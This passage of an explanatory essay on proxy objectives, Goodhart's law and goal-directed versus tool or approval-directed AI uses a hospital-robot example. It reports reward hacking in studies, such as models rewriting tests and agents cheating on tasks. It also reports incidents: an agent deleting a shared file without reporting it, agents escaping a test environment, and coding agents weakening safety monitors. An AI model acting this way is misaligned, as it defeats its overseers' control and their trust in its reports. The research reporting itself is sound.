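The last column keeps the same true values but uses a *heavy-tailed* error, so extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1, so one schedule in 100 has an error above 10. Among 1,000 schedules, the largest error is typically around 40, while hardly any schedule has a true value above 3. The winner is therefore almost always the schedule with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of a schedule picked at random.

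Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this happens quite generally. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the required proxy score eventually brings the expected true value back to the average. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps growing. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first case, since the result is no worse than not optimising, though that would still be bad if a random schedule were dangerous.

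Kwa and colleagues also looked at which kind of error real systems have by examining two open *reward models*, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a piece of text. The scores looked roughly normally distributed on text written by a language model, but one of the two models gave a less clear result on random strings. A direct search for high-scoring text did not find scores extreme enough to cause the problem, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

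### When the error depends on the true value

The independence assumption is doubtful. When the robot leaves a box on a counter, the same action raises the score and lowers the true value. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice, and that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption make their positive result false.

For example, suppose the error has a variance of 4 for ordinary schedules, whose true values lie between −1 and 1, and there is no error for any other schedule. A schedule then needs a large error to get a very high score, and only ordinary schedules have errors. So as the robot compares more schedules, the winner's expected true value settles near 1. If the error had a variance of 4 for every schedule, that value would keep growing, even though there would be more error overall.

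Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when true value and error are both normal but depend on each other. Let $a$ be the variance of the true value, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be high when true values are low. For very high scores, the expected true value as a share of the proxy score is about

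$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

With $a=b=1$ and $c=0$, the share is one half, as in the table. If the errors are larger and usually favour bad schedules, with $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the share is $-0.25$. The top-scoring of 1,000 schedules still has an expected proxy score of 4.6, but its expected true value is about −1.1, which is worse than choosing at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result that the true value keeps rising doesn't cover this case, because it assumes $a > b$.

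They show that even when the true value does rise, its correlation with the proxy falls towards zero among the highest-scoring options. The score can still separate good schedules from ordinary ones, but it is little help in identifying the best of the top few.

The result can be worse when the error is heavy-tailed and also depends on the true value. In another of their examples, the true value is never below 0 and averages 1, and the heavy-tailed error tends to be large when the true value is small. For one setting of the error's tail, options that score above $m$ have an average true value of about $1/m^2$, so those above 10 average roughly 0.01. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a worst case in which the expected true value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of true value.

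A designer can't tell from this which kind of error a particular objective has. But testing the objective on ordinary options mostly reveals ordinary errors, and a strong search will select options that expose unusual ones.

### Values that the goal leaves out

If an objective leaves something out, its errors depend on what is missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a model where people value $L$ attributes of the world but the objective includes only some of them. Every attribute uses up a limited resource, and each has a minimum value.

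"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its first theorem that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out is at its lowest possible value there. If one were not, the system could lower it, use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher.

For example, let $x$ be how fast the robot delivers and $y$ how quiet the wards are. The hospital values $x + y$, but the robot's objective is $x$ alone. The resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither attribute can go below 0. The numbers are from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*.

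Suppose the hospital starts at $(2,2)$, with a total of 4. There is some slack, so the robot can first raise $x$ to 4 without making more noise, and the total rises to 6. To go faster still, it has to give up quiet. It ends at about $(4.25, 0)$, with a total of 4.25. The hospital is slightly better off than at the start but would have done better to stop the robot earlier. If the hospital had started at $(3,3)$, with a total of 6, it would have ended worse off.

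The second theorem is stronger. Under two conditions, the true value eventually falls below any given level, whatever search method the system uses. The first condition is that the lowest possible value of some unmentioned attribute must be low enough. If $y$ could fall to −10, for instance, the robot would end at a total of about −5.7. The second condition is *compactness*, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state.

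Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but the system's objective includes only two of these. Optimising any of the six possible pairs eventually lowered the total value below its starting level.

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm by itself, as the hospital that started at $(2,2)$ shows. It is also too strong because it rules out any measure of value with a worst possible level, and optimisation can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

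He proposes a condition he calls *Actual Balance*, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. The hospital meets this condition at $(3,3)$ but not at $(2,2)$. When the condition holds, optimising the incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start, although the result doesn't establish how long this takes. The condition seems plausible for many things that people value.

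Both versions assume that the attributes compete for the same resource. This is reasonable for a hospital that is already well run, but not for one with a squeaky robot, where new wheels might make deliveries both faster and quieter. Both versions also assume that the system optimises without limit. A robot with wheels and a drawer can make a ward noisier, but it will run out of ways to go faster long before the ward becomes unbearable.

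### What more training did in small experiments

The theory describes a gap between a score and a true value, and a few experiments measure both. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of simple tasks, for language models. In each task, a model moves around a small grid. The *observed reward* is the score available for training, and the *hidden reward* measures what the designer wanted.

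In the Absent Supervisor task, a model can take a shortcut through a square. The observed reward subtracts points for this only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always subtracts them. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini got an average observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden reward of 13.4, each out of about 40. In Tomato Watering, where a model can make dry plants look watered, GPT-5-mini got an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden reward of 3.4.

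These gaps are only weak evidence of reward hacking, because the prompts didn't mention the objective or the penalties, and a model that doesn't know about a penalty isn't exploiting its absence. In the Boat Race task, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. Another model reached 48.4 without being told, which Çağatan and Zhao take as evidence that the missing instructions were not the main problem. But the first model's 31-point rise suggests that they were a large part of the problem for that model.

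A model can also score well for the wrong reason. The model that scored best on not resisting shutdown had mistaken the shutdown square for an item to collect, so it went straight there.

The training experiments are more informative. Çağatan and Zhao trained four open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the bottom and showed no gap of this kind. For the two larger models, the approximate results were:

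| Task and model | Observed reward after training | Hidden reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion parameters (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion parameters | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, both sizes | 22 | 0 |

In Boat Race, the models learned to step onto an arrow square, collect a reward, step back and repeat, without ever going round the track. The untrained model that did complete laps had an observed reward of 24.1, so the loop gives almost as much reward as racing, and training reinforced the loop, which the models found first.

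Çağatan and Zhao give the same explanation for Absent Supervisor. The training method generates several attempts at once and makes the better ones more likely. The models are competent enough to find the shortcut almost immediately, and it scores higher than their other attempts. They never try the safe route, so training can't reinforce it.

This also explains why several fixes failed. Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts did not help, because none of the steps belonged to the safe route. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it, and letting the models see ten past steps instead of two made no difference. A small bonus for varied output did not affect the exploits, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent.

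More training on the observed reward therefore did not close the gap. But in Absent Supervisor, the largest model's hidden reward rose well above where it started, so training on the mistaken objective was still better than no training there. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the two 14-billion-parameter runs in the table before training had fully settled, for lack of money.

### One per cent of bad examples

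*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how imitation and reinforcement learning work together. The models' task is to combine given numbers to reach a target. Each model gets two program files, one for its answer and one containing the test that checks it. The model can edit both, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by changing the test. The researchers check every answer against the original puzzle, but training uses only the test result and a small reward for correct formatting.

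Two of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though cheating was available and would have earned just as much reward.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed its test, which is common practice, and about 1.2 per cent of these had passed by cheating. After this stage, the models still almost never cheated. But most of them started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, ended up cheating more than 96 per cent of the time.

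This is a very direct demonstration of the asymmetry. A rare mistake stayed rare under imitation, but optimisation turned it into the model's usual behaviour. Some models even cheated on problems they had previously been able to solve correctly.

The mistake did not spread in every model. Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent. In a separate experiment with 2,000 examples, increasing the share that showed cheating made three small models start cheating sooner. The examples also affected how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated o4-mini, almost always rewrote the test, whereas a model that had learned to cheat by reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

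### Cheating in current models

Measurements on current models are harder to interpret, because outsiders don't know what the models' training rewarded. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent has to free up space in shared file storage. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The test also counts tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries an agent should respect, so it covers more than reward hacking in the narrow sense.

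The published rates vary enormously. Those for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
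| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range in July 2026 when it tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. The models tried to cheat in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of runs, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). They searched the internet for published solutions, attacked systems outside the task, or looked for answers leaking from the test software. AISI used another AI model to detect the cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model probably missed some cases.

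In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. A program following a fixed procedure would probably have stopped with an error message.

Similar behaviour has also affected real systems outside the intended boundaries of tests. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

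The harm such behaviour usually does is hard to estimate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and an AI classifier rated about 79 per cent of them negligible or minor. Only 6 per cent of the complaints fall under reward hacking, while 43 per cent concern agents that did more than their users wanted. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about some kinds of failure than others.

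### How far the problem can be reduced

Cheating rates in Gray Swan's test range from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable systems inevitably exploit their objectives. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, cheats least, while Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. 茄子 reports AISI's view that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not on capability alone.

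This evidence suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem. It doesn't show that a mistaken goal is harmless, since a developer may get a low rate by finding and correcting the mistakes. The rates also depend on the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but 25 scenarios cannot cover everything an agent might do. Even a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean 80 cases a day for a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks daily.

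Whether cheating on small tasks predicts worse behaviour is less certain. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that it does. Anthropic research from August 2026, which InternetUA mentions, supports this view, since models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

Limited optimisation can also do more good than harm. If a score's errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing the best-scoring of ten schedules is better than choosing at random, and choosing the best-scoring of a thousand is better still. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result for objectives that leave things out. If the objective includes the attributes that currently give people the most value per unit of resources, and the system doesn't waste resources, small improvements in the score also improve the true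 value. For example, if the wards are very quiet but deliveries are slow, trading a little quiet for speed is worthwhile.

It is hard to know when to stop optimising. Neth suggests optimising until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better objective, which requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving. That might be enough for a hospital that hears complaints about noise within a day, but it would not help much if the damage took years to appear or could not be undone. Some designs therefore limit from the start how far the system optimises.

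Systems built from examples can also behave badly, as Countdown-Code shows. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, but only 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down.

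The habit carried over to a different problem, where the agents had no teammates' work to look at. Of those who had earlier seen a cheat get accepted, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen nothing. This happened without further training. A hospital that lets its robots learn from one another could therefore end up with a whole fleet leaving boxes on counters, even if only one robot had worked out that this saves time.

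## Why designers choose goals anyway

When a hospital gives its robot a goal, the goal's weights are hard to set, a spare label can fool the scanner, and boxes get left on counters. Designers accept these problems for mostly good reasons, but some of those reasons show only that a goal is convenient, not that the machine needs one.

### A short goal for a long behaviour

The goal "Get every ward its medicine by nine" takes one sentence to state however many lifts and doors the building has, while a table of responses can grow exponentially with the number of lifts and doors.

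Suppose the hospital has 40 wards and staff can set a deadline at any half-hour of the day. That gives $40 \times 48 = 1{,}920$ possible delivery goals, and eleven yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one, since $2^{11} = 2{,}048$. The goal can be this short partly because the robot also has a map, which may contain millions of numbers and which it needs to turn the goal into a route. The saving comes from using the same map for all 1,920 goals, so a robot that only ever makes one delivery would save little.

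Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discusses a version of this argument in *Learn policies or goals?*, an essay on Arbital. He had proposed training AI systems to take whatever action an overseer would most approve of. Other researchers objected that the simplest description of a policy is often a goal plus a world model, so a system could learn the goal with less data and computation than it would need to learn the policy directly.

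Christiano replies by imagining that you have to earn the approval of an alien overseer. You could watch the aliens and run an *inverse reinforcement learning* algorithm, which looks for the reward function that best explains someone's behaviour. You would then help the aliens get what they seem to want. A system trained on approval could do the same. It might start with another strategy and later find a better one, but Christiano expects it to earn at least as much approval in the long run as the inverse reinforcement learning strategy would.

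If Christiano is right, a system can benefit from the short description without having the goal as its objective. His system would treat the inferred goal as an approximation and depart from it if it predicted that users would object to the consequences. A planner with the same inferred goal as its objective would keep pursuing it despite those objections. The drawback is that nobody wrote the inferred goal down. It exists only inside a trained system, and the CoinRun experiments showed how hard it can be to identify such a goal.

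### Cheap data and expensive data

Christiano's critics also pointed out that there is already plenty of data about how the world works and what people want. Training a policy directly requires feedback on individual decisions or demonstrations by experts, and both take a lot of people's time. If a delivery involves 200 decisions and a porter needs ten seconds to judge each one, judging the whole delivery takes about 33 minutes. Checking whether the box arrived takes a few seconds, and the hospital's lift logs take no extra work to collect.

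Christiano thinks a system trained on approval can also use the easily collected data. It needs only enough judged actions to confirm a few hypotheses, such as "the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes". It can then observe people in many other settings to infer which outcomes they desire. He thinks a good predictor could probably guess that hypothesis without any judged actions.

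This seems right, but a few dozen judgements could fit more than one account of what porters approve of, just as the staff's labelled deliveries fitted more than one concept of a delivery. A system that learns the porters' goal has the same problem. So easily collected data are a strong reason to learn a world model, but a weaker reason to prefer learning goals to learning what people approve of.

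### Situations nobody listed

If a ward moves, a planner needs only a new map and delivery list. Training towards a goal may not give the same advantage, since a trained policy may run without any planner. Researchers have tested this by training some copies of a model on outcomes and others on examples, then changing the task.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) did this with an 11-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is imitation learning from example answers.) In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to say "left" or "slightly right" instead. The prompt stated the rules each time.

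| Task under the changed rule | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card figures count solved games, while the navigation figures count correct single steps. Most of the difference comes from imitation making the model worse. Guessing among a handful of directions would score far better than 1.3 per cent, so the model trained by imitation probably kept giving compass directions that the new rule did not allow. The model still needed some imitation to produce answers in a stable format before reinforcement learning could help.

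Later work suggests that the training examples caused much of the problem. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary imitation with suitable data can match or beat reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the examples to close the gap. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for using examples of uneven quality and small or early models. It also notes that they often measured whether a model kept its old abilities instead of whether it gained new ones.

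*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most informative comparison of reinforcement learning and imitation. A reinforcement learner makes many attempts at each problem, whereas an imitator usually gets far fewer examples. When Hou and colleagues gave the imitator as many correct attempts as the reinforcement learner had, it generalised much better. It generalised as well as the reinforcement learner when they matched the total number of attempts, and better than the reinforcement learner when the examples also came from a careful mixture of sources.

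Researchers found that larger sets of examples include more of the rare solution methods, and that these methods carry over to new problems. If a method appears in one attempt in 100, ten examples have about a 10 per cent chance of including it, and 1,000 examples are almost certain to.

So much of reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the number and variety of attempts, which a model trained by imitation can have too. But the correct attempts still have to be identified, and for these problems a program does that by checking the answer. The designer has therefore still written a goal, and used it to choose the examples. As in Countdown-Code, those examples can include attempts that passed the check by cheating.

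Results for robots are also mixed. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared the two kinds of training on a model that turns camera images and instructions into the movements of a robot arm. Imitation succeeded about 78 per cent of the time in familiar conditions and 55 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning succeeded 94 and 75 per cent of the time, and *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) closely reproduced these results. The improvement is large, but it is only slightly larger in unfamiliar conditions (20 points) than in familiar ones (16 points), so reinforcement learning mostly made the arm better at the task in general.

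In *π_RL* (2025), the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to changed surroundings but not to different manipulation tasks. A policy trained towards one goal therefore can't necessarily take on a new goal at any time, as a planner can.

### Moves that no person would make

A designer who fixes a machine's behaviour usually gets behaviour that somebody already knew. The standard example of what this can miss comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move looked like a mistake to many commentators. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000, so a program that only copied people would almost never have chosen it.

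The program had first learned to imitate people by predicting moves in a collection of human games. It then improved by playing against itself, with winning as the objective. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. For comparison, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict experts' moves. That network predicted human moves better and played better at first, but within 24 hours of training AlphaGo Zero was beating it.

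This is strong evidence that a system that pursues a goal can outperform its teachers, at least where the goal is easy to state. The rules of Go define a win exactly, and a program can lose millions of practice games without hurting anybody, but a system working in a hospital has neither advantage.

Imitation and goal pursuit can also overlap. AlphaGo Zero's network learned partly by imitating the moves that its own search had selected. The search looked for winning moves, and as the network improved, it made the next search stronger. Imitation can therefore produce superhuman play if the moves being imitated keep improving, and in this case they improved because the search pursued a goal.

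Christiano's critics also argued that a system that acts on an overseer's approval can never make better decisions than the overseer can judge. He answers that another AI trained in the same way could help the overseer, as long as the two together can evaluate the system's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning offers another way to exceed human performance. It would separate the rational part of people's decisions from their errors, then pursue the rational part with better methods. Christiano finds this appealing but thinks it is not yet clear whether it can work.

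### Waiting for a person

Suppose the hospital's robot plans a route, shows it on a screen, and waits for a porter to press a button. Planning and approval each take a minute. A computer that plans ten times as fast would cut the total from 120 seconds to 66, but even instant planning would leave the 60 seconds of approval.

In general, if human review takes a share $h$ of the time and the rest becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

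$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

With $h = 1/2$, the factor can never exceed 2. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen applies this limit, known as Amdahl's law, to high-frequency trading. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can at most double its speed, which is a crippling disadvantage against competitors that don't wait.

Removing the person also speeds up the task by a larger factor as the machine improves. With the original planner, removing the porter's approval halves the time, from 120 seconds to 60. With the planner that is ten times faster, it cuts the time from 66 seconds to 6.

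But this argument depends heavily on what else takes time. If the drive to the ward takes ten minutes, removing the approval from the original robot shortens the delivery from twelve minutes to eleven, and a careful hospital might well keep the porter. The hospital could also have the porter approve one plan for the whole morning. That would take little time, though the porter could no longer catch a bad decision the robot made on the way.

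Keeping a person involved helps only if the person can still improve the decision. Gwern describes chess matches between teams of people and computers. At first the people chose most of the moves, then they picked between the computer's suggestions, and by around 2007 human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. In a hospital, a porter knows things that the robot doesn't, such as which patient is about to go to surgery, so porters may be able to improve the robot's decisions for some time yet.

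### The dispute over tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a general design for advanced AI that leaves people to carry out the actions it identifies. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, which he thought had neglected the idea. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reposts his proposal, compares two programs that calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An *agent* then carries out the action, whereas a *tool* displays it in a form people can understand, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives.

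Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores routes and shows the best one, but it has no goal that would be served by tricking anyone into taking it. If programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run this way and that advanced AI probably would too. People could then also inspect a system's predictions and safely test a utility function before giving it to an agent.

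Karnofsky responded to three objections to tool AI. Some people thought that advanced AI would have to improve itself and would become an agent in the process. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. Others worried that a system would act dangerously to gather data. He answered that a tool treats its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more. The last objection was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore theories about safe goals, so the remedy would be to stop such people from launching agents.

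Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that building an AI that recommends plans without carrying them out avoids less of the difficulty than it seems to. Such a tool still has to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, and find good plans without checking every possibility. It also has to explain the result. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence as a cancer cure, people may be unable to confirm by hand that the resulting protein will fold as predicted.

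Designers could require the tool to produce plans that people understand, but the tool would then be choosing its output for its effect on what people believe. One commenter imagined a patient asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and close, the patient gives up and dies, and the disease is gone at no cost.

Karnofsky responded that ordinary software development had repeatedly overcome such difficulties. He could use Google Maps' results, for example, even though it doesn't think as he does. Yudkowsky considered Google Maps far too simple for the comparison. He also disputed that software usually makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mixture without a user's approval, but people mostly notice the small part of software that interacts with them.

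Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool itself is one of its owner's most useful resources. A sufficiently capable tool asked for the best plan to achieve almost anything might therefore recommend turning itself into an agent with that goal, or propose a complicated plan that has this effect. Commenters objected that a route-finder asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells does not give directions to Timbuktu, and that Armstrong was speculating about undefined systems. He replied that the argument certainly holds in a toy example, but that establishing how far it applies to real systems would take much longer. The recommendation would be harmless if people understood it and declined, so the danger lies mainly in plans too complicated for anyone to notice what they do.

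Gwern argues that agents have an advantage over tools in learning as well as speed, because a system that can choose its actions can also choose its data. Suppose the robot needs to find the heaviest load it can take up a ramp, to within a thousandth of the possible range. With randomly chosen loads, it would need on the order of 1,000 trials. If it always tries the middle of the remaining range, it needs about ten, because each trial halves the range. Gwern also argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can learn to take no action where actions don't help. This argument assumes the agent has enough training data to learn when not to act, and it covers only performance, not the harm an agent might do while learning. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power.

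One reply is that the two kinds of system specialise, with prediction supplying most of the intelligence even if an agent then uses it. For GPT-3.5, for instance, about 99.9 per cent of the training compute went into predicting a fixed collection of text, and a small amount of further training turned the predictor into a chatbot. This is a fair objection to the argument about learning, at least for models of that generation, but it doesn't affect the argument about speed.

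*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* includes the judgement that both sides were fairly wrong, because single systems had become far more general than supporters of tool AI expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". The claim about agency is now out of date. Karnofsky was right that a very capable system could work as a tool, as chatbots did for several years, but he seems to have underestimated how quickly people would want the same models to carry out the work.

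### What users ask for

People rarely want a plan for its own sake. Gwern writes that they want to be at their destination rather than get good advice about a route. The ward sister would likewise prefer medicine in the cupboard to good instructions for fetching it.

The way people now use AI fits this. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a shift from chat and web search to delegated work. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70 per cent of users of its agent Codex in May 2026 gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour. The number of individual users who are not software developers had risen 137-fold since August 2025. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and people who choose an agent probably want to delegate more than most, but growth this fast is hard to explain unless many of them found the results useful.

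OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents finish research tasks inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated rates of success without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

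OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the figures do not show how much the agents themselves have improved. Success also depends on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, quotes the company as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

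Delegating a task can be worthwhile even if the agent succeeds less than half the time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's work takes one, and a failed attempt is useless. At March's rate, delegating saves an average of $0.23 \times 3 = 0.69$ hours of work but adds an hour of checking, so the researcher loses about 19 minutes. At October's rate, it saves $0.46 \times 3 = 1.38$ hours, for a net gain of about 23 minutes. If checking took an hour and a half, delegating would lose time even at October's rate. The time spent checking therefore limits what delegation can save, which is another form of the speed limit and gives people a reason to check less.

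OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep them. The company also reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, so delegating carries risks beyond failed tasks.

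### A default or a necessity

In 2019, Shah assessed the main arguments for building goal-directed AI. He concluded that designers would probably build such systems by default, because people can easily phrase what they want as goals and reinforcement learning is meant to produce systems that pursue them. He did not think this made goals necessary.

One argument for goal-directed AI is that it would be useful, because people have goals and want help with them. Shah points out that this only requires the person and the AI *together* to be goal-directed. For example, the person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. He adds that this might still be unsafe, since very powerful optimisation could do a lot in a day. He also grants that if the AI were much more intelligent than the person, it would probably be best to delegate most decisions to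 it, and the AI would then look mostly goal-directed.

Shah gives little weight to the fact that humans, the only generally intelligent beings we know of, pursue goals. That is close to a sample of one, or a few if we count animals such as octopuses, and evolution produced all of them by a blind search that engineers need not copy. Some people also favour goals because they make a system's results predictable, just as anyone can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat them at chess without predicting his moves. Shah replies that engineers usually know more about a system they have built than they could infer from its goal alone.

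He thinks the argument from superhuman performance is good, because pursuing goals is one of the few known ways to exceed human ability. His example is move 37. He still sees alternatives, such as a system that learns to reason as people do and then reasons for much longer than a person could. The comparisons between imitation and reinforcement learning give this some support, since imitators did well with enough varied examples. But in those experiments and in AlphaGo Zero, something still had to pick out the successful attempts.

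Shah also doubted that ordinary reinforcement learning would scale to jobs like running a company, because the system would have to run one many times to learn from the results. OpenAI's figures neither confirm nor refute this. Its agents have improved quickly on tasks of a few hours, which a developer can repeat thousands of times in training, but still succeed less often on the longer ones.

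## Designs that limit how far a system pursues goals

A system can choose its own actions without deciding which long-term consequences are worth pursuing. The three-layer robots kept planning manageable by having the planner plan only routes. Other designs restrict what the system's choices are scored on, so that people consider some of the long-term consequences instead, or nobody does.

### Acting on approval

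Christiano's approval-directed agent is the simplest example. As he describes it in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the agent estimates how its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,A(a') \mid o\,]$$

Here $A(a')$ is the overseer's rating of the action. A goal-directed robot takes the service lift because it predicts that the medicine will then arrive by nine, whereas an approval-directed robot takes it because it predicts that a porter would rate taking the lift highly. The porter may well have the deadline in mind, but the porter, not the robot, works out that the lift helps meet it.

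The designer has to specify who the overseer is and what "at length" means, which could be a few hours at a desk. The porter doesn't have to rate every action, because the robot predicts the ratings, so one porter can oversee many robots. The imagined porter can also have more time, computers and assistants than any real porter. The easiest case Christiano considered was a system that could answer questions in ordinary language. A designer could ask it how the overseer would rate each action, and today's language models can answer such questions, though not always correctly.

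Rating an action takes less knowledge than rating a whole future. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer can guide the AI well without knowing where the diamond is, as long as they judge which box is more likely to contain it using at least as much evidence and thought as the AI does.

### Why it is meant to fail gently

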